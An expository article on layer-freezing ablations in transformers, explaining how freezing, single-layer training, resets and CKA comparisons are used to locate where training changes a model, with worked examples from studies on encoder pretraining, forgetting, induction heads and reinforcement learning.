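# Freezing layers during training to locate where a transformer stores a change, and what the method can show

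## How a layer-freezing ablation works

Layer freezing means keeping some of a neural network's layers at their starting weights while the others train. Engineers use it to save memory or to help a model keep the abilities it already has. Researchers also use it in an experiment called a layer-freezing ablation, or freeze ablation. They train one copy of a model in the ordinary way and a second copy with a block of layers frozen, then compare the two on some test. If the second copy lacks the improvement that the training normally brings, they infer that the improvement depended on changes in the frozen block. An ablation usually removes part of a network to see what fails without it, but a freeze ablation leaves every part in place and only prevents the chosen layers from changing.

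Researchers mostly use layer-freezing ablations to find where in a network some piece of training left its effect. It is less clear than it seems that the method can show this, and much of the difficulty comes from how the experiment works.

### Layers, weights and phases of training

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. It adds something to it:

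$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector arriving at layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention adds and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP adds. The running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, describes it as a shared channel that, at any depth, equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, ignoring the rescaling steps that real models put in between. So every layer receives the accumulated output of all the layers below it. "Low" layers are near the input, and "late" layers are near the output.

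The weights are the adjustable numbers inside these parts. During training, the model makes a prediction and a loss function measures how wrong it is. The training algorithm then computes a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. An optimiser moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

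Training usually has several phases, each with one objective and one body of data. Pretraining on general text comes first. Later phases include continued pretraining on specialised text, fine-tuning on examples of a task, and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good outputs. Most freeze ablations of language models are done in one of these later phases, so the frozen layers are already useful and just stop changing. A few studies freeze layers at their random starting values, which is a harsher test.

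A transformer can be pretrained with masked language modelling (MLM), which hides some of the tokens and trains the model to predict them from the text on both sides, or with causal language modelling (CLM), which trains it to predict each token from the ones before it. MLM yields an error signal only at the hidden positions, commonly 15 or 30% of the text, whereas CLM yields one at every position. The same network can be trained with both. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) inserted a stretch of CLM into a model's MLM training by changing only the loss and the mask that controls which tokens each position can attend to.

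### The ablation in symbols

Write $\theta^0 = (\theta^0_1, \dots, \theta^0_L)$ for the weights of an $L$-layer model at the start of a phase. The free run trains every layer and ends at $\theta^{\text{free}}$. Now choose a set of layers $S$ and repeat the phase from the same $\theta^0$, with the same data and the same number of steps, but without updating the layers in $S$. This run ends at $\theta^{-S}$, where $\theta^{-S}_\ell = \theta^0_\ell$ for every layer in $S$. If $M$ is a downstream score, meaning performance on some task after the phase, the drop that the freeze causes is

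$$D(S) = M(\theta^{\text{free}}) - M(\theta^{-S}).$$

A drop means little unless it is compared with the gain from the phase, $G = M(\theta^{\text{free}}) - M(\theta^{\text{ref}})$. The reference model $\theta^{\text{ref}}$ did not go through the phase. It is either the starting model or a control that had the same amount of ordinary training instead.

In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) froze the token embeddings and the first $N$ layers of BERT, a twelve-layer model, and fine-tuned the rest. On a test of grammatical judgement, the model scored 58.3 when fully fine-tuned, 47.5 with the first nine layers frozen, and 29.4 with all twelve frozen, which left only the output layer to train. With 29.4 as the reference, the gain from full fine-tuning is $G = 58.3 - 29.4 = 28.9$. Freezing the first nine layers lowers the score by $D = 58.3 - 47.5 = 10.8$, or about 37% of that gain.

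Those scores are averages over five runs. Averaging is necessary because runs of the same recipe differ through random choices alone, and this seed noise can hide the effect of a freeze or even reverse it. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a two-layer model took 19,500 steps to learn a hard addition task. Freezing its input layer for the first 1,000 steps cut that to 11,500 with one seed but delayed learning with another.

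Freezing a layer does not cut the network in two. Gradients still pass through it to trainable layers below, as a toy network with two one-number layers makes plain. Each layer adds its weight times its input to the stream, so for an input $x$ the lower layer gives $h_1 = (1+a)x$ and the upper layer gives $h_2 = (1+b)h_1$. Let $x = 1$, $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, let the target output be 3, and let the loss be half the squared error. The output is 1.5, so the error is $-1.5$, and the gradient for the lower weight is

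$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial a} = (h_2 - 3)(1+b)\,x = -1.5 \times 1.5 \times 1 = -2.25.$$

The upper weight $b$ appears in this product as a multiplier. Freezing the upper layer stops updates to $b$ but leaves the multiplier in place, so training still updates $a$. With a step size of 0.1, $a$ rises to 0.225. The upper layer then adds $0.5 \times 1.225 = 0.6125$ to the stream, up from 0.5. Its output changes because its input has changed, even though its weight is fixed. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) makes the same observation about full transformers, where fixing weights leaves the residual stream connected, so the input to a frozen layer can change.

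The effect of freezing therefore depends on the depth of the frozen layers. If researchers freeze the bottom layers together with the token embeddings, those layers produce the same output vectors for a given input throughout training. If they freeze a middle block, its weights stay fixed, but its outputs can still change because the layers below it are still training.

### Four questions and their tests

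"Where is the new ability stored?" runs together four questions, each with a test of its own.

| Question | Test | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers changed? | Measuring change | Compares each layer before and after the phase |
| Which layers had to be free to change? | Freeze ablation | Repeats the phase with a block fixed |
| Which layers suffice alone? | Single-part training | Repeats the phase with everything except one layer or block fixed |
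| Which layers does the finished model rely on? | Reset or transplant | Swaps blocks of weights in the finished model, with no further training |

The simplest measure of change is the distance between a layer's old and new weights. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, computed it for every layer of several vision-language models by squaring each weight's change, adding up the squares and taking the square root of the total. This measure may not do much to identify which layers matter. According to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), RL alters only a small subset of weights, but they are spread about evenly over all the layers.

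A freeze ablation tests whether training needs to change $S$ to produce the gain. Li and colleagues, who also froze blocks during RL, call it a "necessary-condition test". The result is specific to the training recipe. A large $D(S)$ means that this phase, with this data and this many steps, did not deliver the gain while $S$ was frozen. A small $D(S)$ means that the gain can arise without changes in $S$, but $S$ may still carry part of the gain in the unfrozen run, where it did change.

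Single-part training uses the same machinery, with $S$ now covering all the layers but one, and it bears on sufficiency. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, turned it into a score for RL called layer contribution, the fraction of the full gain that comes back when layer $\ell$ trains in isolation:

$$C_\ell = \frac{M(\theta^{\text{only }\ell}) - M(\theta^0)}{M(\theta^{\text{free}}) - M(\theta^0)}$$

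These fractions can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. If each of two layers can recover 80% of the gain on its own, their contributions total 1.6.

Resets and transplants work on a model whose training is over. A reset puts a block back to its weights from before the phase; a transplant copies a block from one finished model into another. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, give a formula, taken from earlier work, that covers both:

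$$\tilde\theta = \theta^0 + \gamma \circ (\theta^{\text{free}} - \theta^0)$$

The mask $\gamma$ holds a 0 or a 1 for each weight, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 on $S$ and 1 elsewhere resets $S$, and the reverse transplants $S$ into the model from before the phase. Nief and colleagues refined this by switching weights token by token, in models that had learned invented facts about films. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first name in the sentence and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy, while using them at all the remaining positions instead restored almost none.

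The four questions can have different answers even in a small network. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained a simple handwritten-digit classifier and reset its layers one at a time to their random starting weights. Resetting the first layer ruined the classifier, while resetting any other hidden layer did little harm. The distance a layer's weights had moved during training did not predict the damage from resetting it.

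### Measuring change in representations

Weights can move a long way without altering what a layer computes, so researchers also compare representations, the vectors a layer produces for a set of inputs. The usual score is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Feed the same $n$ inputs to two networks. Collect one layer's vectors from the first network as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the corresponding vectors from the second as the rows of $Y$, and subtract from each column its mean. Then

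$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the root of the sum of squared entries. The formula never matches neuron to neuron. In effect it draws up, for each network, a table of how similar every input is to every other, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two tables.

A score of 1 means that both networks arrange the inputs in the same pattern, apart from rotation and uniform scaling, though their weights may differ completely. A score of 0 means that no feature in one network correlates linearly with any feature in the other over these inputs.

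Suppose a layer in one network has a single feature, with values $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ on four inputs. Its CKA is 1 with a second network whose feature has values $(2, 2, -2, -2)$, and 0 with a third whose feature has values $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. With a fourth network that has both the first and third networks' features, its CKA is $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, so two networks can have a fairly high CKA even when one has a feature that the other lacks.

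Researchers often report $1 - \text{CKA}$ as a divergence. With few inputs, the usual estimate of CKA is too high (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026), so unrelated representations score above 0. A raw CKA value therefore needs a baseline for comparison, such as the CKA between two runs that differ only in their seed.

### What a location reading assumes

Of the tests in the table, only resets and transplants work directly on the finished model. A freeze ablation repeats the training with the layers in $S$ frozen, which produces a different model. The layers outside $S$ train alongside frozen layers and end up with different weights than in the free run, so $D(S)$ compares two training runs.

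Zhang, Bengio and Singer found a large difference between freezing blocks during training and resetting them afterwards in a 152-layer image classifier. Trained normally, the classifier misclassified 8.54% of test images. When they held most of its blocks at random starting values throughout training, the error rose only to 9.17%. Resetting the same group of blocks to their starting values after normal training did far more damage, because the trained network relied on them even though it could have reached nearly the same accuracy without training them.

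To get from a drop in $M$ to the statement that the phase's effect sits in $S$, one has to assume three things:

- There is no compensation, meaning that the trainable layers do not learn, because $S$ is frozen, what $S$ would have learned in the free run (as the lower layer of the toy network does if training continues, since $a$ reaches 1 and the output hits its target without any change in $b$).
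- Freezing has no side effects, so that the drop comes from the missing changes in $S$ and not from training that has become slower or less stable.
- The benefit divides by layer, so that each block holds a portion of it that does not depend on what the other blocks have learned.

In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models that mix attention layers with recurrent layers, which read a text in order and keep a running summary of it. Normally, the recurrent layers came to do most of the retrieval of earlier tokens. When the recurrent layers were frozen partway through training, the attention layers immediately became much better at retrieval.

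Experiments on a translation model in *Not all parameters are born equal* (Bogoychev, 2020) cast doubt on all three assumptions, though Bogoychev froze types of component across the whole network, at random values, rather than blocks of layers. The full model scored 24.3 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, after 19 passes through the data. Freezing all the attention parts lowered the score by 2.0 points, and freezing all the feed-forward parts lowered it by 1.1. Training also took longer to converge, at 23 and 26 passes respectively. Bogoychev's explanation is that each type can mostly fill in for the other. Freezing both lowered the score by 19.9 points, compared with the roughly 3 points expected if the benefit divided neatly between them.

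## The case that freezing a block shows where a change is kept

The best argument that freezing a block shows where a change is kept comes from comparing several freezes of the same training run. Touchent and de la Clergerie compared freezes of the CLM detour, in which a model trained with MLM switches to CLM for a while and then switches back. The detour leaves the model better at its tasks, even though the finished model never uses CLM. To find out which changes the improvement needed, they froze two different blocks of layers, and froze one of them in two different phases.

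### The detour and its benefit

Their model is an encoder, a transformer that reads a whole text in both directions and turns it into vectors for tasks such as classification. They started from ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder with 22 layers and about 150 million weights, and trained it with CLM on 10 billion tokens of biomedical text, mostly scientific articles, clinical guidelines and medical theses. Then they restored attention in both directions and trained the model with MLM for 1 billion tokens, hiding 15% of them. During this second phase, the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's steps, fell to a tenth of its peak.

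The comparison model had the same data, schedule and optimiser, but it trained with MLM in the long first phase, with 30% of the tokens hidden. Over 10 billion tokens, MLM gives about 3 billion predictions to learn from, compared with about 10 billion for CLM. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the benefit to CLM's denser signal, which they say reshapes the low layers to represent features specific to medical text. The gains in two languages fit this explanation. ModernCamemBERT's original training included no biomedical sources, so it had more to learn, and it gained 2.8 points from the CLM phase. Its English counterpart had probably been trained on medical papers already, and it gained only 0.3 to 0.8.

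They then fine-tuned each finished model on eight French medical tasks, nine times per task with different seeds. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The starting model averaged 56.7, the MLM-only model 58.9 and the detour model 61.6. The detour model scored highest on all eight tasks, by margins ranging from 0.1 points on one test of spotting medical terms to 6.1 on coding cancer cases. Four tasks account for 83% of the total margin.

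### The three freezes

Touchent and de la Clergerie tested layers 0–7 first because comparisons of representations had suggested that CLM changes those layers far more than MLM does. They ran three freezing experiments, all on the French 22-layer model.

| Frozen layers | Phase of the freeze | Average F1 | Drop from the free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.6 | – |
| 0–7 | CLM | 59.3 | 2.3 |
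| 8–14 | CLM | 61.2 | 0.4 |
| 0–7 | Return to MLM | 61.2 | 0.4 |

Freezing layers 0–7 during CLM tested whether the benefit needs those layers to change. The freeze removed 2.3 points of the detour model's 2.75-point advantage (before rounding) over the MLM-only model, or about 84%. The model still ended 2.6 points above its starting score, so the layers that stayed trainable did learn from the medical text.

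Freezing any third of the network might cause a similar drop of about two points, because it leaves fewer weights to train. The freeze of layers 8–14 tests this possibility. With seven layers frozen instead of eight, in the same phase and with the same data, the drop was only 0.4 points.

Touchent and de la Clergerie also tested whether the low layers have to be free whenever the objective changes. When the model returns to MLM, every position can again attend to the text on both sides, and the benefit might come from the low layers readjusting to that. They let CLM run normally and froze layers 0–7 only for the return, so those layers kept the weights they had at the end of CLM. The layers above had a billion tokens in which to adjust, and the model again scored only 0.4 points below the free run.

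### Why the contrasts count for more than one drop

Touchent and de la Clergerie found a 2.3-point drop when they froze layers 0–7 during CLM. That result alone would fit many explanations, such as too few trainable weights, a general disturbance to training, or a special need for the low layers to adapt to any new objective. But each of these also predicts a sizeable drop in at least one of the other two runs. In those runs, which changed either the block or the phase, the drop almost disappeared. A rival explanation has to account for all three results.

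The contrast between blocks is better evidence than the contrast between phases. The return to MLM is a tenth as long as the CLM phase and uses a falling learning rate, so freezing a block during it removes far fewer updates. One would expect a small drop even if the low layers were equally important in both phases. The blocks are better matched, but not perfectly, because the low layers supply the input to everything above them. Freezing the low layers might also harm ordinary MLM training, and Touchent and de la Clergerie did not run a control to test this.

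A contrast between blocks can also arise by luck. In the two-layer model of *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, freezing the input layer sped up the learning of addition with one seed, while freezing the output layer delayed it by 14,000 steps. With a second seed, both freezes delayed it. A six-layer model showed no consistent difference between layers either, and Jayadev Billa, who ran the experiments, concluded that the freezes gave no reliable causal evidence. The nine seeds in the French study guard against luck in fine-tuning, but they do not show how much the result would vary if the long CLM phase were repeated.

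Touchent and de la Clergerie name two limits. They ran the freezes only on the French 22-layer model, where the detour helps most, and they say that repeating them in English or on a larger model would strengthen the case. Their blocks of seven or eight layers are also coarse, so the layers that matter could be a few within 0–7. They conclude only that the low layers had to change during training, not that those layers store the benefit. They report separately that copying those layers into the MLM-only model did not transfer the benefit.

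### Freezing and forgetting in image networks

Six years earlier, in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) used freezing to find where in a network forgetting occurs when training on a new task makes performance on an old one collapse. They used image classifiers of three designs, none of them transformers. In one set of experiments, a network learned to tell apart pictures of aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and then pictures from five other categories. Each task had its own output layer, and the two tasks shared all the layers below.

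Ramasesh and colleagues froze blocks of increasing size, starting from the lowest layer, while training on the second task. Freezing the lowest few layers hardly affected accuracy on that task, so learning it did not require those layers to change. This is only indirect evidence about forgetting, which is a loss of accuracy on the first task. For direct evidence, they finished training on the second task and then reset some layers to their weights from the end of the first. Resetting the highest layers raised accuracy on the first task much more than resetting the same number of low layers.

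They also checked how much of the old skill the network could still support. One network's accuracy on the first task fell from 86.9% to 47.5% after it learned the second. A linear classifier trained on that network's activations after the drop reached 80.2%. The same kind of classifier reached only 44.7% on the activations of an untrained network, so most of the information needed for the old task had survived. In the other two network designs, the linear classifier came within about a point of the accuracy before forgetting. After forgetting, the linear classifier also relied less on the final layers and more on earlier ones.

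In a further experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues froze the lower layers as the second task had left them, reset the upper layers and retrained only those on the first task. Retraining just the last couple of stages nearly restored the original accuracy. This is stronger evidence of where the change is kept than freezing alone would give, because the resets, the linear classifier and the retraining all point to the top of the network.

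Even so, two of their results do not fit the view that forgetting is damage to the upper layers. The network forgot less if they first trained only the new output layer, with the layers below frozen, and then trained the rest as well. They took this as a sign of co-adaptation, in which the shared layers adjust to an output layer that is still random. They also built an artificial case in which the two tasks used features that did not overlap, and the network forgot nothing even though the final layer's weights changed a great deal. A large change in the upper layers is therefore not enough to cause forgetting, and the harm it does depends on the features the lower layers supply.

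*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result about depth in transformer encoders. Forgetting fell most when freezing limited training to the output classifier or to small added modules. Full fine-tuning changed representations most clearly in the deepest layer. The paper does not claim a unique cause, partly because its direct measurements came from somewhat different models and tasks.

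In these studies, freezing the low layers did little harm to learning a new image task. If freezing them badly hurt learning in every network, the 2.3-point drop in the French result would be weak evidence of where the change is kept. The comparison is loose because the networks are so different, but it suggests that the method can give different results for different kinds of training.

### Clamping a computation during training

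Freezing keeps part of a network as it was before training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did roughly the reverse by giving part of a network the finished form of its computation from the first training step and observing how the rest learned. They call this clamping, and they applied it to activations (the values a network computes for a particular input) rather than weights.

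They studied the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel within a layer's attention. They trained a small transformer with two attention-only layers on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image to label. The third image always matched one of the first two, and the labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to find the answer in the sequence. For a long time it guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Then its accuracy suddenly rose to 99.99%.

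A jump like this can happen when several parts must all work before any of them is useful. Singh and colleagues illustrated the point with a toy model that learns the product of three vectors, and single numbers are enough to see why it works. Let the output be $abc$, let the target be 1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The gradient for $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial a} = -(1 - abc)\,bc.$$

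If all three numbers start at 0.1, the gradient for $a$ is about $-0.01$, so $a$ barely moves. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at their final value of 1, the gradient is $-0.9$, about ninety times larger, and $a$ moves smoothly toward its target. Ordinary freezing can also slow the parts that are still free to train. For example, freezing $c$ at 0.1 keeps a small multiplier in the gradients for both $a$ and $b$.

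In the real network, Singh and colleagues clamped one step after another:

- With the whole first-layer computation supplied, the jump became much sharper, taking about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000.
- With the matching of images supplied, so that only the copying of labels remained to be learned, the jump disappeared and learning was smooth.
- With the copying supplied, a short plateau and a quick jump remained. These largely went away once the first layer was supplied as well.

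They concluded that three parts interact to produce the jump: the first layer, which passes information about each item to the next position, and the matching and copying steps in the second layer. They checked this independently by changing the data. Adding more kinds of image slowed the matching but not the copying, and adding more labels did the opposite.

This is perhaps the most detailed evidence that intervening during training can separate the parts of a learned ability. It also suggests that whole layers may be the wrong unit to freeze. Matching and copying both take place in the second layer, so freezing that layer would stop both without separating them. The ability does not depend on one particular head either. When Singh and colleagues switched off all but one of the second layer's eight heads throughout training, the remaining head learned the task, whichever one it was, though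 more slowly than the full network.

They had a practical reason to clamp activations rather than weights. They first tried fixing the first layer at weights taken from a fully trained network. The second layer learned very quickly when those weights came from a network with the same random initialization. With weights from other initializations, learning was slower and varied a good deal, even though each of those first layers worked correctly. The first layer can write the same information into the residual stream in many different ways, and the second layer has to learn to read the particular one used.

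Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, that two competing ways of solving a task can share parts of the network. In their setup, the ability to learn from the sequence could emerge quickly only while the strategy that later replaced it was also developing. Freezing part of the network to block one strategy could therefore also hold back the other.

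### Choosing where a change goes

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) provide the clearest recent contrast between blocks in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained language models to make choices for fictitious characters with hidden preferences, such as how much a character cared about the noise or price of a washing machine. The training data showed only which options were correct. They then asked the models to state the preferences as numbers, and called a model faithful if its stated numbers matched those implied by its choices.

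Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, learned to choose well when every layer could change, but its reports were not faithful. Atkinson and colleagues then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. They used adapters, small trainable additions to weights that otherwise stay fixed, so a frozen layer was one without an adapter. The model still chose well, and its reports were markedly more faithful. The freeze-ablation drop $D(S)$ for faithful reporting was therefore negative, since freezing the later layers produced an ability that the run with every layer trainable lacked.

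Smaller adapters might have caused the improvement, so they froze the early layers instead. Faithfulness was then about zero or negative in every case. The fairest comparison is between training the first 20 layers and training the last 20, because both train half of the model's layers. Training the first 20 gave much more faithful reports than training the last 20, where faithfulness was about zero.

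Evidence from finished models agrees with this. In a larger, 64-layer model with every layer trainable, faithful reports appeared late in training. Atkinson and colleagues compared an early, unfaithful version with a later, faithful one by removing the adapters from successive layers. The faithful version responded to the removal five or six layers earlier in the network. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough in the network for existing mechanisms in later layers to put it into words, though they do not explain why the preferences move.

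*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports a related result from using fine-tuning to transfer a liking for a particular animal to a model. Adapters in the first 14 of 28 layers transferred the preference better than adapters in all 28, for all five traits tested and both adapter sizes, with three seeds each. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) recommends much the same allocation for continued pretraining. Its rules for which layers to freeze are based on layer-by-layer measurements made beforehand, such as where the probability of the target token changes most.

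These experiments support the idea that it matters where a change goes, but they also complicate the claim that freezing shows where a change is kept. Qwen3-14B could learn to make the right choices with its trainable layers at the bottom or at the top, so the freeze, rather than the training data, determined where the preferences went. A researcher who knows where a change ended up in the frozen run still has to show that it goes to the same place when every layer is trainable.

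### The claim if the assumptions hold

A location reading of the French encoder results rests on three assumptions: the other layers do not compensate, freezing has no side effects, and the benefit divides by layer. If all three are true, each drop can be read as the frozen layers' share of the benefit. Layers 0–7 then account for 2.3 of the 2.75 points and layers 8–14 for 0.4, which leaves almost nothing for layers 15–21. Freezing layers 15–21 during CLM should therefore barely reduce the benefit. Touchent and de la Clergerie did not test this, but someone could. A clear drop would mean that the shares add up to more than the whole benefit and that at least one assumption is false.

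The shares cover only changes in weights. Layers 0–7 kept training while layers 8–14 were frozen, so the frozen block's inputs, and therefore its outputs, could still change. Those outputs may have mattered a great deal to the benefit.

On that reading of the shares, the claim is that about 84% of the detour's advantage over equal training with MLM comes from changes the CLM phase makes to the weights of layers 0–7, and that these changes still have their effect after the return to MLM. The claim is about this 22-layer encoder, trained on this data and schedule.

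## The case from training one part of the model alone

If the French encoder keeps the benefit of its CLM phase in layers 0–7, then training only those layers during that phase should produce most of the benefit. This is single-part training, the reverse of a freeze ablation. Success seems to be better evidence of location than a drop in a freeze ablation, because almost anything that disturbs training can cause a drop, while one layer is unlikely to produce the whole network's gain by chance. The change must also be in the trained part, since nothing else could change, but ordinary training may not put it in the same place.

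### From the last few layers to the best block

In early work on transformers, Lee and colleagues asked how many of a model's final layers need fine-tuning. They used 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. They froze the token embeddings and at least the bottom half of the layers, trained the rest, and looked for the smallest number of trainable layers that kept 90% of the fully tuned score. Excluding the test of grammatical judgement, which they treated as an outlier, they needed about a quarter of the layers in the larger models and three to five of the 12 in the smaller ones.

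However, 90% of the score can be much less than 90% of the gain, as their averages for the 12-layer BERT show.

| Task | Only the output layer trained | Last three layers trained too | All layers trained | Share of full score | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 78.1 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 99% | 93% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 56.4 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 97% | 92% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 57.5 | 62.3 | 67.6 | 92% | 48% |
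| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 81.5 | 85.4 | 90.3 | 95% | 44% |

On the paraphrase task, the model reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score with none of its 12 layers trained, and training only the last three gives less than half of the improvement that full fine-tuning adds. On sentence similarity, training those three layers gives nearly all of the improvement. Whether a quarter of the layers is enough therefore depends on the task and on whether the result is measured as a share of the full score or of the improvement.

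Lee and colleagues also included the top layer every time in the part they trained, so their experiments could not show whether training only a lower block would have worked as well.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tuned a single block of an image classifier, with the others frozen, on data that differed from the original training data. The best block to tune depended on the kind of difference: the first for blurred or noisy images, a middle one for new varieties of object within the old categories, and the last for a changed relation between objects and labels. Tuning the right block worked as well as tuning the whole network, or better. The result for blurred images makes sense, since a repair near the input lets the rest of the network work as before. The overall pattern suggests that training one part alone can reveal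 where in a network a mismatch occurs, even if full training would have spread the repair more widely.

### One layer trained with reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues trained language models with RL one layer at a time. Their only change to ordinary RL for reasoning was to freeze all layers but one. In GRPO, the best known of the algorithms they used, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average reward more likely and the others less likely.

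Suppose a model scores 40 before RL and 60 after RL on all its layers. If training only one layer raises the score to 56, that layer's contribution is (56 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.8. If training it alone raises the score to 62, its contribution is 1.1, which means that training the one layer worked better than training all of them.

Zhang and colleagues studied seven models on mathematics, code generation and tasks in which the model acts as an agent over several steps. They found that training a single layer could recover most of the gain from full training, and in some cases surpass it. The best layers were in the middle of the stack, while layers near the input and output contributed substantially less. The ranking of layers was strongly correlated across datasets, tasks, model families and algorithms.

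The study is broad but somewhat less varied than it looks. Both model families, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, come from the same developer, and two of the three algorithms, GiGPO and Dr. GRPO, are modifications of the third, GRPO. Finding the same ranking in an unrelated model trained with an unrelated algorithm would be stronger evidence of a general rule about transformers.

The contribution score is also less reliable when the full gain is small. If full training raises a model from 40 to 44, a one-point difference between seeds in the single-layer run shifts the contribution by 0.25, and noise in the other two scores can shift it further. A contribution slightly above 1 could therefore be luck, or it could be real, since freezing sometimes improves results. Lee and colleagues found that their 24-layer models classified sentiment better with 12 to 16 layers frozen.

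Another difficulty is that a model can gain points on a reasoning test by learning to finish within the length limit. These tests usually cap the length of a response, and a response that hits the cap before giving an answer counts as wrong. Learning to finish is probably a smaller change than learning to reason better, and training any one of many layers might be enough to produce it. Counting the responses that hit the cap before and after training, for both the single-layer run and the full run, would show how much of the gain comes from finishing more responses.

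### Contributions are not shares

If layers 12, 13 and 14 of an invented model each have a contribution of 0.8, the total is 240% of the gain. The trouble goes deeper than the sum, because training only layer $\ell$ is the same thing as freezing all the others. With the starting model as the reference, and $S$ standing for every layer except $\ell$,

$$C_\ell = 1 - \frac{D(S)}{G}.$$

Layer 12's contribution of 0.8 means that freezing all the other layers together reduces the gain by 20%. If this drop measured the share of the gain held by the frozen layers, they would hold 20% and layer 12 would hold 80%. By the same reasoning, the run that trains only layer 13 implies that all the other layers, including layer 12, together hold 20%. Layer 12 cannot hold both 80% of the gain and at most 20%. This contradiction arises whenever two layers' contributions add up to more than 1, provided that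 no layer holds a negative share.

The three scores show that each layer can produce most of the gain when trained alone. These scores could be the same whether full training changed mainly layer 12, mainly layer 14, or all the layers a little. The same ambiguity arises even in a model with two adjustable numbers if changing either one can correct the output.

In the French experiments, freezing layers 0–7 during CLM amounted to training everything above them (and whatever else stayed trainable). This recovered only about 16% of the advantage over equal training with MLM, so training the upper layers was not sufficient in that recipe. Only a run with layers 8–21 frozen could show whether training layers 0–7 would be sufficient.

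### What ordinary reinforcement learning changes

Zhang and colleagues describe the gains from RL as concentrated in a few layers. This is well supported as a claim about which layers can produce the gain when trained alone, but an ordinary RL run spreads its weight changes much more widely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports that, across ten models and seven algorithms, RL changed 5 to 30% of the weights, and these were scattered through nearly every weight matrix.

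In a stricter version of single-part training, the same study trained only the scattered weights and kept all the others fixed. This recovered the test accuracy and produced a model nearly identical to the fully trained one. Training a single layer can match the accuracy but cannot reproduce the fully trained model, because full training also changes weights in the other layers.

One layer may still account for most of the benefit in the ordinary run. Weights can change without helping, so the useful changes may be concentrated in a few layers even when the changes overall are spread evenly. The single-layer score cannot show whether this is the case, because it comes from a run in which everything else was frozen.

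### Thirteen numbers throughout the network

A much smaller intervention makes the same difficulty plainer. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a model of 7.6 billion weights with RL by adjusting only 13 numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, is an extreme form of LoRA, a common kind of adapter. The correction that it adds to a frozen weight matrix $W$ is

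$$\Delta W = U\Sigma R V^\top, \quad\text{where}\quad R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe the few directions in which it acts most strongly. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which set how much of each $P_i$ to add. Matrices throughout the network can share the same $v_i$, so the total number of trained values can be as low as one.

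The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable numbers and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce worked examples, reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

Morris and colleagues also trained the model on harder problems and averaged its scores on six mathematics tests. The average was 40.3 before training, 50.1 after training 13 numbers and 55.2 after training every weight. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about 66% of the gain from training every weight, and training 196 numbers produced 87%.

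In this second set of results, the untrained model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K rather than 76%. Morris and colleagues took the higher figure from another study. An accuracy of 91% is a gain of about 3 points over the higher baseline but 15 over the lower one. Testing conditions, including the prompt and how the answer is extracted, can evidently affect accuracy as much as training does. The choice of baseline therefore affects any score that divides by a gain, including layer contributions.

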